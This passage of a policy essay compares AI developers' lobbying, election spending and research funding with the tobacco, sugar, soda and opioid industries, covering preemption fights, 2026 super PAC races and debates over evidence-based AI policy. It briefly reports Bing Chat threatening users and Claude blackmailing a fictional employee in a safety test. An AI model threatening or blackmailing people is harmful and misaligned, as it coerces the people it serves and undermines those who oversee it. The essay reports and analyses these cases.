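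Republican leaders tried again that autumn to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also directed the Commerce Department to identify burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them, and called for a proposal for a federal law that would leave child safety rules in place. A president cannot repeal a state law by order. A court must find that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a federal law, and Congress has passed few laws on AI. The order may still have discouraged some states from regulating AI, especially those that needed the money.

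By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden state AI laws. Both the draft behind the FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal, and Anthropic's leaked draft would have limited how strict some state safety laws could be. Both drafts offered a national standard in exchange, which makes them more like the 2009 tobacco law than the California soda bargain.

### The case for one national rule

*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies argue that 50 different sets of rules would slow development and give China an advantage. The best form of this argument is that a restaurant chain can ban smoking in one city and allow it in the next, but an AI developer trains one model at enormous cost and sells it everywhere. If California required companies to train their models differently, people in Ohio would get the Californian version without having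 voted for any Californian legislator. If New York then required something incompatible, no model could satisfy both states. The federal government also knows far more than any state about biological and nuclear weapons, and so about which abilities to test for.

This is a good argument for national rules on training and testing. It is much weaker for laws on how people use AI, such as in hiring, insurance or products for children, where companies already follow different state laws. The conflict between states is also mostly hypothetical so far. New York's RAISE Act ended up close to California's SB 53, and OpenAI and Anthropic now support both. There is also little sign that state laws have slowed developers down. After SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the two companies kept releasing new models rapidly.

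A federal floor would not give the companies the single rule they want, because states could still add to it. Only a ceiling would do that, so Congress would have to decide how strict the national standard should be and who could tighten it later. The 2025 moratorium avoided that decision by setting no standard, which made the companies' complaint about a patchwork of state laws hard to accept as stated. A company worried only about inconsistency should have been willing to accept a demanding federal law if it applied uniformly.

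### AI money in the 2026 elections

Less than two months after the Senate's vote, some of the industry's richest backers launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, with about $100 million. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future followed the example of Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that spent heavily in 2024 to reward friendly candidates and punish hostile ones. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws.

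A rival network, Public First, started a few months later. It wants stronger safeguards and gets much of its support from Anthropic. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Amodei gave it $1 million, and his company gave millions to a linked non-profit on condition that none of the money was spent on elections. The condition does limit how the non-profit can use Anthropic's money, but if that money pays for policy work, the non-profit can spend more of its other donors' money on campaigns.

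#### The Bores primary

The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the assemblyman who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act and ran in the June 2026 Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat in Congress. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million to defeat him, and Public First spent about $15 million to help him. Sledge's analysis of federal records gives a slightly lower total of $21.3 million, which is more than two fifths of what the two networks spent on primaries nationwide.

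Bores came second. The winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its opponent without electing an industry ally. It may have mainly wanted to frighten other legislators. Nobody can measure whether this worked, because a legislator who drops a bill for fear of a super PAC has no reason to say so.

#### The November results

The networks became more cautious after the primaries. Voters were angry about AI's threat to jobs and about data centres, which house the computers that run AI models. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on seats its candidates were sure to win.

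Its largest spending in a competitive race was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. The writer Molly White, who tracks political spending by technology companies, puts the sum closer to $4.1 million. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the national results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

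Public First had mixed results too. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, reports that the group spent $600,000 against Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost in November. Most of the Republicans whom either side supported in close races lost, and these losses seem to reflect a poor election for Republicans more than voters' views on AI law.

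White's headline figure of $250 million includes about $170 million spent by cryptocurrency companies. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 seats. She argues in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) that crypto groups spend small sums supporting near-certain winners to improve their success rate and reward loyalty. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats could serve the same purposes.

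#### How far this resembles the opioid lobby

The Pain Care Forum's members outspent their opponents by more than 200 to one, and reporters needed leaked or requested documents to learn how they worked together. The AI industry, by contrast, funds both sides of the debate over regulation. In the Bores race, the side that wanted more regulation spent almost twice as much as the side that wanted less. Super PACs must also report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, so voters who know where to look can find Brockman's and Amodei's names. Non-profit groups linked to the super PAC networks do not have to name their donors, which watchdogs have criticized.

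Donors from both camps still have a large stake in AI. Ordinary people worried about their jobs, or about their children's use of chatbots, have much less to spend, but they do have some help. In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win a Republican primary for the House. The Guardrails Alliance, which describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger AI regulation, then spent $612,000 against her, and she lost.

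The closest match to the opioid industry's allied groups comes from the older business of Meta, now an AI developer. In 2022 the *Washington Post* reported that Facebook, as Meta was formerly called, had quietly provided much of the money for the American Edge Project, which used small-business owners in its campaign against tougher competition laws for technology companies. No internal papers comparable to the Pain Care Forum's have yet shown an AI developer organising patients, parents or small firms to oppose AI safety laws. The forum had been meeting for eleven years before anyone published its papers, so it is too early to conclude that AI developers have done nothing similar.

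In October, Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million left. The candidates it helped win safe seats will be able to vote in the new Congress on any bill to override state AI laws.

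## Paying for research and asking for more evidence

Legislators who discount what lobbyists tell them may still listen to scientists. Tobacco, sugar and soft drink companies all paid for research, and much of it was sound. A company can change what a field believes without false results by funding some questions and ignoring others, supporting scientists who already lean toward its position, and publishing only favorable results. It can then say that governments should wait for more studies.

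### How money shifts a field without fraud

Philosophers of science call one of these methods industrial selection. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) explains that an industry picks scientists whose methods and views happen to suit it, funds them and otherwise leaves them alone.

Suppose twenty honest scientists study whether a product is harmful, and each completes one study a year. Ten use a method that detects harm in eight studies out of ten. The other ten use a less sensitive method that detects it in two out of ten. Half of the year's twenty studies report harm. The manufacturer then gives the second group enough money to do three studies each a year. The field now produces forty studies a year, of which only fourteen, or 35 per cent, report harm, although nobody has changed a method or hidden a result.

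The effect grows over time, because scientists with more funding publish more, get better jobs and review other people's papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of drugs for irregular heartbeat. Drug companies supported researchers whose methods tended to show that the drugs worked, and some of those researchers became leaders in the field. In 1989 a large trial found that two of the drugs had more than doubled the death rate among heart attack survivors.

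A company can also change how strong a result must be before it counts. Meta's own researchers used a lenient statistical threshold when they measured whether Facebook improved people's well-being. A later project by Meta and academics on the 2020 election used a stricter one. It found a 2.6 per cent drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who left Facebook, but classed the drop as not significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. The correction was good practice, since anyone who tests many outcomes will find some differences by chance. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that the same result would have counted under the threshold Meta had used for benefits, and they object that Meta's researchers were stricter about harms than about benefits.

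### The tobacco research committee and the "doubt" memo

The tobacco companies set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954, after the Plaza Hotel meeting, and renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research ten years later. In 1986 the council boasted that it had spent more than $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares tobacco and technology money in universities. Abdalla and Abdalla accept the council's figures and acknowledge that much of the work was good. But most of it was unrelated to tobacco's effects on health.

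Lawyers often chose the projects. They rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous or nicotine addictive, and looked for research that might tie lung cancer to something other than smoking, such as keeping pet birds. They also paid for work on the basic biology of cancer, which was valuable and did not threaten cigarette sales. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), a study of the leaked Brown & Williamson papers, found that scientific merit played little part in the choice of outside projects. The grants were also useful in court. At a trial in Mississippi in 1990, jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the council had supported.

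Industry funding was also associated with different conclusions. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero compared 106 review articles on the health effects of secondhand smoke. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it was not harmful, compared with 10 of the 75 by other authors. The companies looked for scientists who already had doubts, so their choice of scientists could explain this gap as easily as pressure on those scientists.

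The most quoted sentence about this strategy is "Doubt is our product", from a paper written at Brown & Williamson in 1969. The writer called doubt the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind, and "the means of establishing a controversy". SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* shows that the paper was a plan for advertisements, though people often cite it as a plan for buying science. The company would add text disputing the case against smoking to its cigarette advertisements, and it tested some for its Kool brand. Nobody is sure who wrote the proposal, but SourceWatch guesses that it was a brand marketing supervisor.

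In a 1972 memo, Fred Panzer, who worked in public relations at the Tobacco Institute, told its president that the industry had followed a single "holding strategy" for nearly twenty years. In a passage from the federal fraud case that SourceWatch reproduces, he said this meant "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it" and encouraging scientific research. The Surgeon General had by then concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, so the research Panzer wanted to encourage would delay acceptance of a finding scientists had already made.

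The 1998 settlement dissolved the council, and Kessler's 2006 ruling barred the companies from re-creating it in another form, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*. Several medical journals, including the *BMJ*, now refuse papers funded by the tobacco industry. Tobacco in Australia cites a 2017 review that supports this caution. Of the tobacco papers by industry authors in a toxicology journal, 76 per cent reached conclusions that suited the industry and none reached unfavourable ones.

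### The sugar review

Sugar producers paid for science in this way before the tobacco companies did. They set up a research foundation in 1943, and the tobacco committee later hired the foundation's first scientific director, Robert Hockett. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) examines the sugar industry's dealings with a federal programme on tooth decay that began in 1971. It found that 78 per cent of an industry submission went into the government's call for research proposals. The programme looked for ways to protect teeth, such as a vaccine, and left out research that might have hurt sugar sales.

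A year later, Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz made a more famous accusation in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), based on more than 340 documents, mostly letters between the industry and two scientists. In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation agreed to pay nutrition researchers at Harvard $6,500, or about $50,000 in 2016 money, to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. John Hickson, the foundation's research director, set the review's aim, supplied articles and read drafts. When he saw the result, he told the researchers it was "quite what we had in mind".

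The review appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 and did not mention the foundation's money. It concluded that there was "no doubt" that the only dietary change needed to prevent heart disease was to eat less cholesterol and replace saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat (quoted in UCSF, 2016). Kearns and her co-authors argued that the Harvard researchers had used a double standard, criticizing studies that implicated sugar while excusing similar weaknesses in studies that implicated fat.

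The historians Johns and Oppenheimer (2018) disputed this account in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, published in *Science*. They pointed out that the Harvard researchers, led by Mark Hegsted, had just finished a study when the sugar industry approached them. In that study, saturated fat raised cholesterol levels and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for the study, and the result went against its interests. The foundation learned of the findings and then paid the same researchers to expand on them.

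CUNY SPH's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) summarises the rest of Johns and Oppenheimer's case. The American Heart Association and the government had already accepted that fat was the problem, while few experts blamed sugar. Food companies paid for research on both sides, and journals did not require authors to disclose such funding. "There was no 'smoking gun,'" they wrote. They added that they were not defending the sugar industry and that exposing other companies' tactics was still worthwhile.

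Kearns, Schmidt, Apollonio and Glantz replied in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the historians had criticised press coverage instead of the research. They denied having concluded that the review "meaningfully shaped the course of dietary science and policy". Johns and Oppenheimer answered by quoting what members of the group had told journalists, including that the review helped "derail the discussion about sugar for decades". Johns and Oppenheimer's argument is more convincing. Kearns had also said in her university's announcement that the review helped shape public and scientific opinion.

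On the larger question, the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Johns and Oppenheimer show that the Harvard researchers believed what they wrote, and nobody has shown that they would have written anything different without the money. But industrial selection works this way, and Hickson did not have to corrupt anyone because he could pay respected scientists who already agreed with him to say so at length in a leading journal. It is much harder to show that the funding changed what Americans ate, since most experts already blamed fat.

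A later paper, *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies* (Kearns, Apollonio and Glantz, 2017), gives stronger evidence of worse conduct. It describes animal research that the foundation paid for around 1970. Early results strengthened the case that sugar raises triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood linked to heart disease. The foundation stopped the funding and never published the results. The Sugar Association, its successor, said the project had run late and over budget. This may be true, but a sponsor that can end a study after seeing the first results can always give a reason like this.

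### Coca-Cola and exercise

In August 2015 the *New York Times* reported that Coca-Cola had given $1.5 million to start the Global Energy Balance Network, a group of scientists who argued that Americans worried too much about food and too little about exercise. One of its leaders, Steven Blair, said in a video that there was "virtually no compelling evidence" that fast food and sugary drinks were to blame for obesity. Coca-Cola had also registered the group's website, but the network's president, James Hill, said the company was "not running the show."

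That November the Associated Press published emails showing that the company had helped choose the group's leaders and edit its mission statement. The University of Colorado, where Hill worked, returned $1 million, and the network closed within weeks.

Exercise is good for people, and Blair had studied its benefits for decades before the network existed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite Coca-Cola's support for such work as an example of "industrial distraction", in which a company pays for real and even important research into other causes of a harm. Each study may be correct, but the public still hears a great deal about exercise and less about sugar, and comes away thinking the main problem is people's own laziness. The tobacco council's work on pet birds had the same purpose, though much less scientific value.

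### Technology money in universities

*The Grey Hoodie Project* looked for the same pattern in computer science. Its title alludes to Project Whitecoat, under which Philip Morris recruited European scientists to dispute the dangers of second-hand smoke. Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, then at Toronto and Harvard, searched the websites and CVs of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley for mentions of money from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Facebook and OpenAI.

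| Professors | Company grant or award, where known | Any tie, including past jobs and student funding, where known |
|---|---|---|
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Working on AI | 48 of 83 (58%) | 75 of 85 (88%) |
| Published on AI ethics | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out everyone whose funding the researchers couldn't trace. The 77 professors with a company grant or award made up 29 per cent of the full list. The broader count also includes internships and student fellowships from many years earlier. Professors who had written on AI ethics were no more likely to have had a company grant than AI researchers in general, so the figures are not evidence that companies singled out their most likely critics.

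Abdalla and Abdalla said they could not prove any intention to influence research, because no lawsuit had forced technology companies to open their files. They showed that ties were common but did not test whether professors with company money reached different conclusions, a test Barnes and Bero had done for tobacco. Their data end in 2020, so they do not cover the AI industry's relations with universities since ChatGPT's release.

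There was some evidence at the time of direct pressure inside the companies. Leaked documents showed Google telling its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain topics. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, lost her job after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google had asked her to withdraw the paper or take its employees' names off it. She says Google fired her, while the company says it accepted her resignation.

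Bak-Coleman and colleagues think technology companies have an advantage that tobacco companies lacked. Anyone could recruit smokers and follow their health, as Hill and Doll did. Researchers who study how a social media feed affects people usually need data that only the company holds, and Meta and X have cut back the tools that outsiders used to collect it. When Meta worked with academics on the 2020 election, every experiment needed the company's approval, and the academic observer who oversaw the project called the arrangement "independence by permission". Around that election, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced the amount of harmful content during the study. The journal's editors and reviewers did not know this.

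Three months later, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the result by examining 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49 per cent of the papers, at least one author had a recent link to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journal's rules covered. A reader could find such a link in only 20 per cent of the papers. Papers with links were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and rare in research on how the platforms work.

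This looks like distraction, but the study cannot show what caused it. Companies may steer scientists towards studying users, or scientists who study users may have more reason to work with companies. The study also defined a link broadly, counting even having written a paper with a company's employee. The researchers disclosed that two of them belong to a university centre that has received money from Microsoft, which shows how hard it is to find anyone with no connection to these companies.

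Most of this evidence is about social media. Researchers who study AI depend on companies in similar ways, because few universities can afford to train a leading model and nobody outside a company can examine its unreleased models without permission.

### When asking for evidence delays it

Politicians and academics, as well as companies, have called for more evidence in the AI debate. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, he wrote that California's approach "must be based on empirical evidence and science". *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that a government that insists on strong evidence before it acts may never get it.

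Their first reason is that developers choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, though one would have helped other researchers. A second reason is that some harms are much easier to measure than others. Developers can easily train a model not to insult a group of people, but subtler prejudice in how it describes them tends to survive the training. A third reason is that a clean record is weak evidence that a rare catastrophe won't happen. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine times without disaster before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made engineers less cautious.

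#### The quotation test

Casper and colleagues ask readers to guess where three statements came from, with the identifying words removed. One speaker wanted "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". Another acknowledged that the risks might justify a precaution but said that "current evidence suggests otherwise". The third thought the science was "too uncertain to justify drastic action at this time".

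The first was a cancer doctor testifying to Congress about tobacco in 1965. The second was a group of members of Congress, led by Zoe Lofgren, opposing SB 1047 in 2024. The third was the physicist Fred Singer, arguing against action on climate change in 1990.

The test shows that nobody can tell a good demand for evidence from a bad one by its wording, but not that Lofgren was wrong. A sensible person facing a false alarm would use the same words, and a collection of false alarms would make such demands look reasonable. The cases differ in how much evidence existed at the time. The doctor spoke a year after the Surgeon General's report, whereas no AI model had caused anything like the mass casualties that SB 1047 was meant to prevent.

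#### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues usefully distinguish between substantive rules and process rules. Substantive rules limit what a developer may do, such as whether it may release a certain model. Process rules govern how the developer works and what it must record. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules quickly, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

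"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" proposes 15 measures, none of which depends on any particular danger being real. Governments would set up institutes to study AI. Developers would register their most advanced models, assess the risks, allow outside assessments, and report serious incidents. They would also have to document their security, their use of computing power and any procedure for shutting a model down. Courts could compare one company's records with another's, and the law would protect whistleblowers. By the paper's assessment, the United States fully met only one of the 15 goals in February 2025, by having a government AI institute. California's SB 53 has since made several of the others law for large developers.

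Requiring companies to keep records would also weaken the incentive to stay silent that lawsuits create. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns companies about engineers who describe a possible defect in an email, because an opposing lawyer may later show the email to a jury. If the law requires such records, a company's lawyers can no longer advise against keeping them.

Developers might object that reporting rules are the first step towards stricter ones, as Emerson did when she opposed the voluntary guidelines on food marketing. Casper and colleagues answer that stricter rules would follow only if the reports persuaded legislators that they were needed. This is a good answer in principle, but it assumes legislators will read alarming reports sensibly. They also call the cost of extra paperwork practically negligible, which is more plausible for registering a model than for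 commissioning regular outside assessments.

### The case for evidence before costly rules

The paper's main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which Rishi Bommasani and sixteen other academics published in 2024. They argued that if legislators want "highly committal policy", the evidence for the risks should meet a high standard, because a law made without understanding the danger could fail to reduce it or do more harm than good.

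They wanted researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the danger that AI adds to what people can already do. If a chatbot explains how to grow a dangerous microbe, for example, the marginal risk depends on how much more it helps someone than a library or search engine would. If it hardly helps more, a law restricting chatbots will cost a great deal and prevent very little harm. Money spent on controlling the sale of laboratory materials might save more lives.

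Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, object to any use of estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe. "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions," they wrote in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from past impacts and the laws of motion. Nobody has either kind of basis for estimating the chance that AI destroys humanity, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard experts' numbers as personal guesses that sound like measurements. They think governments should prefer policies that would do good even if the risk turned out to be tiny. They also warn that restricting who may build advanced AI could leave it in the hands of a few companies, which would be dangerous in itself.

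Casper and colleagues criticize the Bommasani article with a complaint also made about tobacco research. Five of its authors, including a vice president at Meta and founders of several AI companies, had for-profit ties that it did not disclose. In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that some of them had unlisted affiliations, but it gave no names. Readers deserved to know about these ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong, and the complaint covers only five of the seventeen authors.

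The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also called for a registry and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues found the proposals too vague. In 2025 many of Bommasani's group argued in *Science* that policy should help generate evidence as well as follow it. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency and whistleblower protection. The camps disagree mainly over rules that could stop a company from releasing a model, such as the blocking power in the federal proposals. Such rules require someone to decide how much evidence is enough while the evidence is still poor.

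### Measured harm and forecast harm

Tobacco companies asked for more research into a harm that doctors had already measured. Hill and Doll had published their findings before the research committee existed, and researchers had more deaths to count in every later study. The evidence for catastrophic risk from AI is still mostly tests, forecasts and a few alarming incidents, so asking for better evidence is more reasonable now than it was for tobacco companies in 1972. It is also more dangerous if the forecasts are right, because conclusive evidence might come only from the catastrophe itself.

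The tobacco council's lawyers turned down projects based on the premise that smoking was dangerous, whereas AI developers pay for tests designed to find danger and publish alarming results, such as Claude blackmailing a fictional employee in a test.

That does not free the research from industry influence. A company that markets itself as careful, or that wants a certain law, may benefit from frightening findings, as LeCun has alleged. Industrial selection can work in either direction. If developers mostly hire and fund people who expect a catastrophe, the field will produce many papers about catastrophe, even if everyone involved is honest. Research on other subjects, such as discrimination in hiring or the effect of chatbots on lonely people, may then get less attention than it deserves. Nobody has yet compared the conclusions of AI researchers who take the industry's money with those of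 researchers who don't, as Barnes and Bero did for research on second-hand smoke.

The tobacco comparison fits present harms better. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million users, that is more than a million people a week. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the figure, which the tobacco council would never have done. But the figure does not show whether ChatGPT made those people safer or less safe. To find out, independent researchers would need to follow users over time and read their conversations, with consent and privacy protections. OpenAI holds the records and decides who may study them, unless a court or legislature intervenes.

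## How much the comparison can prove

Anyone who predicts that AI developers will behave like cigarette companies is arguing by analogy. They list features shared by a familiar case, the source, and a less familiar one, the target, then conclude that something else true of the source is probably true of the target too. For example, a critic might note that both industries earn large sums, employ skilled lobbyists and give money to universities, then conclude that AI developers are also hiding what they know, as cigarette companies did.

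According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning*, nobody has ever found an acceptable rule for judging arguments from analogy, and counting similarities does not work. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on their axes, as the Earth does, and that some also have moons. He concluded that they might have living creatures too, but he had no way of knowing which of these similarities, if any, had made life possible on Earth.

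An argument of the same kind led to a new opioid. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds with structures similar to morphine's, hoping they would relieve spasms. One of them, meperidine, made the tails of mice curl into an S, an effect previously seen only with morphine. He guessed that it might also relieve pain, and later tests on animals and people confirmed this. Schaumann had better grounds than Reid, because a drug's structure helps determine what it does in the body.

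The philosopher Mary Hesse turned this difference into a requirement that the shared features be causally connected, in the source case, to whatever the argument carries over. The encyclopedia considers this slightly too strict, because Benjamin Franklin reasoned well without meeting it. He listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity and correctly guessed that metal points would attract lightning too, without knowing how those properties were connected to the attraction. The encyclopedia also describes a looser version by Paul Bartha, which requires a clear connection in the source case between the shared features and the conclusion, and no critical difference in the target case that would break this connection.

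Lobbyists and university grants fail Bartha's first test, because honest industries have them too. The cigarette companies denied that smoking causes cancer because their product killed people in normal use, they could not fix it, and admitting the danger would have driven away customers and brought lawsuits. A critic who expects the same denial from AI developers has to show that the developers are in a similar position.

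The differences between software and cigarettes don't by themselves invalidate the comparison. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a likeness between systems of relations, whether or not the things themselves look alike. The relation compared here is between what a company knows about its product and what it tells people.

The tobacco comparison is unusual because it is about companies rather than technology. In 2023 Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, from parrots to nuclear weapons, in the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*. Almost all described the technology itself, and none likened AI developers to tobacco or drug companies. Maas warned that several analogies are always available and that each favours different rules, so people should ask what else they could have compared AI with. Windows on Theory's *Metaphors for AI,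 and why I don’t like them* (2023) argues that modern AI is fundamentally new and that nobody understands it well enough to draw confident analogies. This is a good reason to distrust comparisons between AI and older technologies, but the companies selling AI can still resemble companies in older industries.

### Four uses of the comparison

People compare AI developers with cigarette companies to predict what the developers will do, to judge their motives, to choose laws and to assign blame. A comparison may be good enough for one of these purposes but useless for another.

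The comparison can predict what AI developers will do only if the causes of the older industries' conduct are present again. This is easy to show for lobbying, but the tobacco comparison then adds very little, because any company facing an expensive law has a reason to fight it. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, gives two reasons to expect AI companies to lobby against restraint, neither of which depends on the history of tobacco: the companies already lobby against regulation, and their leaders expect to gain enormously from further development.

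The history of other industries is only a starting point for judging an AI developer's motives. The cigarette companies' record is a reason to be suspicious when an industry asks for a law, but it doesn't show why a particular AI developer supports one. Judging that requires looking at what the developer has done, and especially at what it has given up by supporting the law.

A remedy suggested by the history of tobacco can apply to AI even if AI developers are entirely honest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded from that history that governments should promote openness about companies' internal risk assessments and research. It also said that transparency alone is not enough, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Legislators who borrow this remedy need to check whether it would work on AI, since publishing a developer's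 test results helps only if the developer has run the right tests.

The comparison is weakest at proving blame. Courts often extend a duty from one case to another by analogy, but they still require proof that the defendant broke it. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because she had no chance to inspect the drink. Another court extended this duty to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But the duty did not cover a workman hurt by a defective crane, because he had been able to examine the crane and knew about its defects. A judge might similarly decide that a chatbot's maker owes a duty to a teenager who cannot inspect the model, but Purdue's guilty pleas would still not be evidence that OpenAI had broken that duty.

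### Testing the shared features

All these industries have profited from products that can do harm, but some could remove the harm more easily than others. A cigarette company could not make its product safe, because the smoke does the damage and the nicotine is addictive. A food company can often improve its product and keep selling it, as British manufacturers did when they cut salt. AI is closest to food here, since a developer can train a chatbot to respond better to suicidal users without losing its business. Some of AI's dangers are harder to remove. For example, a model that finds flaws in software is useful to both defenders and attackers.

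The food industry is also the closest match to AI on proof of present harm, because obesity and suicide both have many causes and it is hard to tell how much a product contributed. None of the three industries is a good match for catastrophic risk, because nobody can count deaths from a disaster that has not happened. An AI developer can hide a worrying test result, but there is no proof of catastrophic harm for it to hide.

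When a biased program rejects a job applicant, or hackers rob a company with a model's help, AI developers cannot argue, as cigarette companies did about smokers, that the victim chose the risk. The closest parallel is second-hand smoke, which harms people who never chose to smoke. AI executives also have a selfish reason to care about safety that tobacco executives lacked, because a catastrophe could kill them too. A tobacco executive could protect himself by not smoking, but an engineered pandemic would be harder to escape.

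Of the three industries, the drug industry is the closest match to AI in its benefits to users. Opioids relieve severe pain, and AI helps people write software, do research and learn, whereas cigarettes offer little beyond pleasure and relief from craving. This difference affects which laws are suitable. American drug companies must show the FDA that a new medicine is safe and effective before they can sell it, and the agency weighs the benefits against the risks. Congress never required such approval for the cigarettes already on the market, and has not required it for AI models.

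Approval before sale would be harder to apply to AI than to medicines. A drug trial tests a fixed compound on patients with a particular disease, while people use the same AI model for thousands of purposes and its developer may replace it within weeks. Approval also did not prevent the opioid crisis. The FDA accepted Purdue's assumption about OxyContin without enough evidence and let the company sell it with a label stating that its slow absorption was believed to reduce the risk of abuse.

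AI is much less addictive than cigarettes or opioids. Nicotine and opioids cause physical dependence, which keeps people buying after they learn of the danger. Some people become attached to chatbots, but that is closer to a junk food habit than to opioid dependence. Businesses can also switch AI suppliers, though it may take some effort. An AI developer that loses its customers' trust therefore has more to fear than Philip Morris did when it finally admitted that smoking was addictive.

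The rivalry between AI developers has no close match in the older industries. The cigarette companies competed for smokers but agreed on what to say about cancer, and they paid for a joint research committee to support that message. AI developers accuse one another of exaggerating danger, and their backers fund opposing political campaigns. They also argue about foreign rivals. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) reports that Anthropic's leadership warned that pausing American development would give power to adversaries, and concludes that this framing encourages faster development. Rivalry makes it harder for companies to keep a shared secret, but it also gives them a reason to cut testing short.

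AI developers differ most from the tobacco, drug and food industries in that they gave early warnings. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, likens the AI industry's influence on research to tobacco's but accepts that these warnings limit the comparison. She allows that they may be self-serving, as Kayser-Bril argues. The closest precedent for an early warning comes from academic science. In 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to stop certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks, and the scientists, who had no investors waiting for a product, did stop.

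These differences most weaken the claim that AI developers are hiding a known danger. Tobacco companies had reason to deceive the public because the harm was proven, and they were able to because they kept a united front. The differences do less to weaken the suspicion that an AI developer might exaggerate its safeguards, as Purdue did in its dealings with the Drug Enforcement Administration. AI developers have deadlines and products to sell, which is all a company needs to do that.

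### What support for a law reveals about motive

Philip Morris supported regulation that suited it, so an AI developer's support for regulation cannot by itself prove good faith. Bayes' theorem, a rule for updating a probability as evidence comes in, shows how much such support should count.

Suppose there are 200 AI companies. Half are sincere, meaning that they want rules that reduce danger even if those rules hurt their business somewhat. The other half are strategic and want only rules that help their business. Among the sincere companies, 90 per cent say they support regulation in general, and 50 per cent support a specific law that would cost them a lot of money. Among the strategic companies, the figures are 60 per cent and 5 per cent. Suppose also that, within each group, companies that say they support regulation in general are as likely as the others to support the costly law.

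| What the companies do | Sincere | Strategic | Share that are sincere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Support regulation in general | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Support regulation in general and the costly law | 45 | 3 | 94% |
| Support regulation in general but not the costly law | 45 | 57 | 44% |

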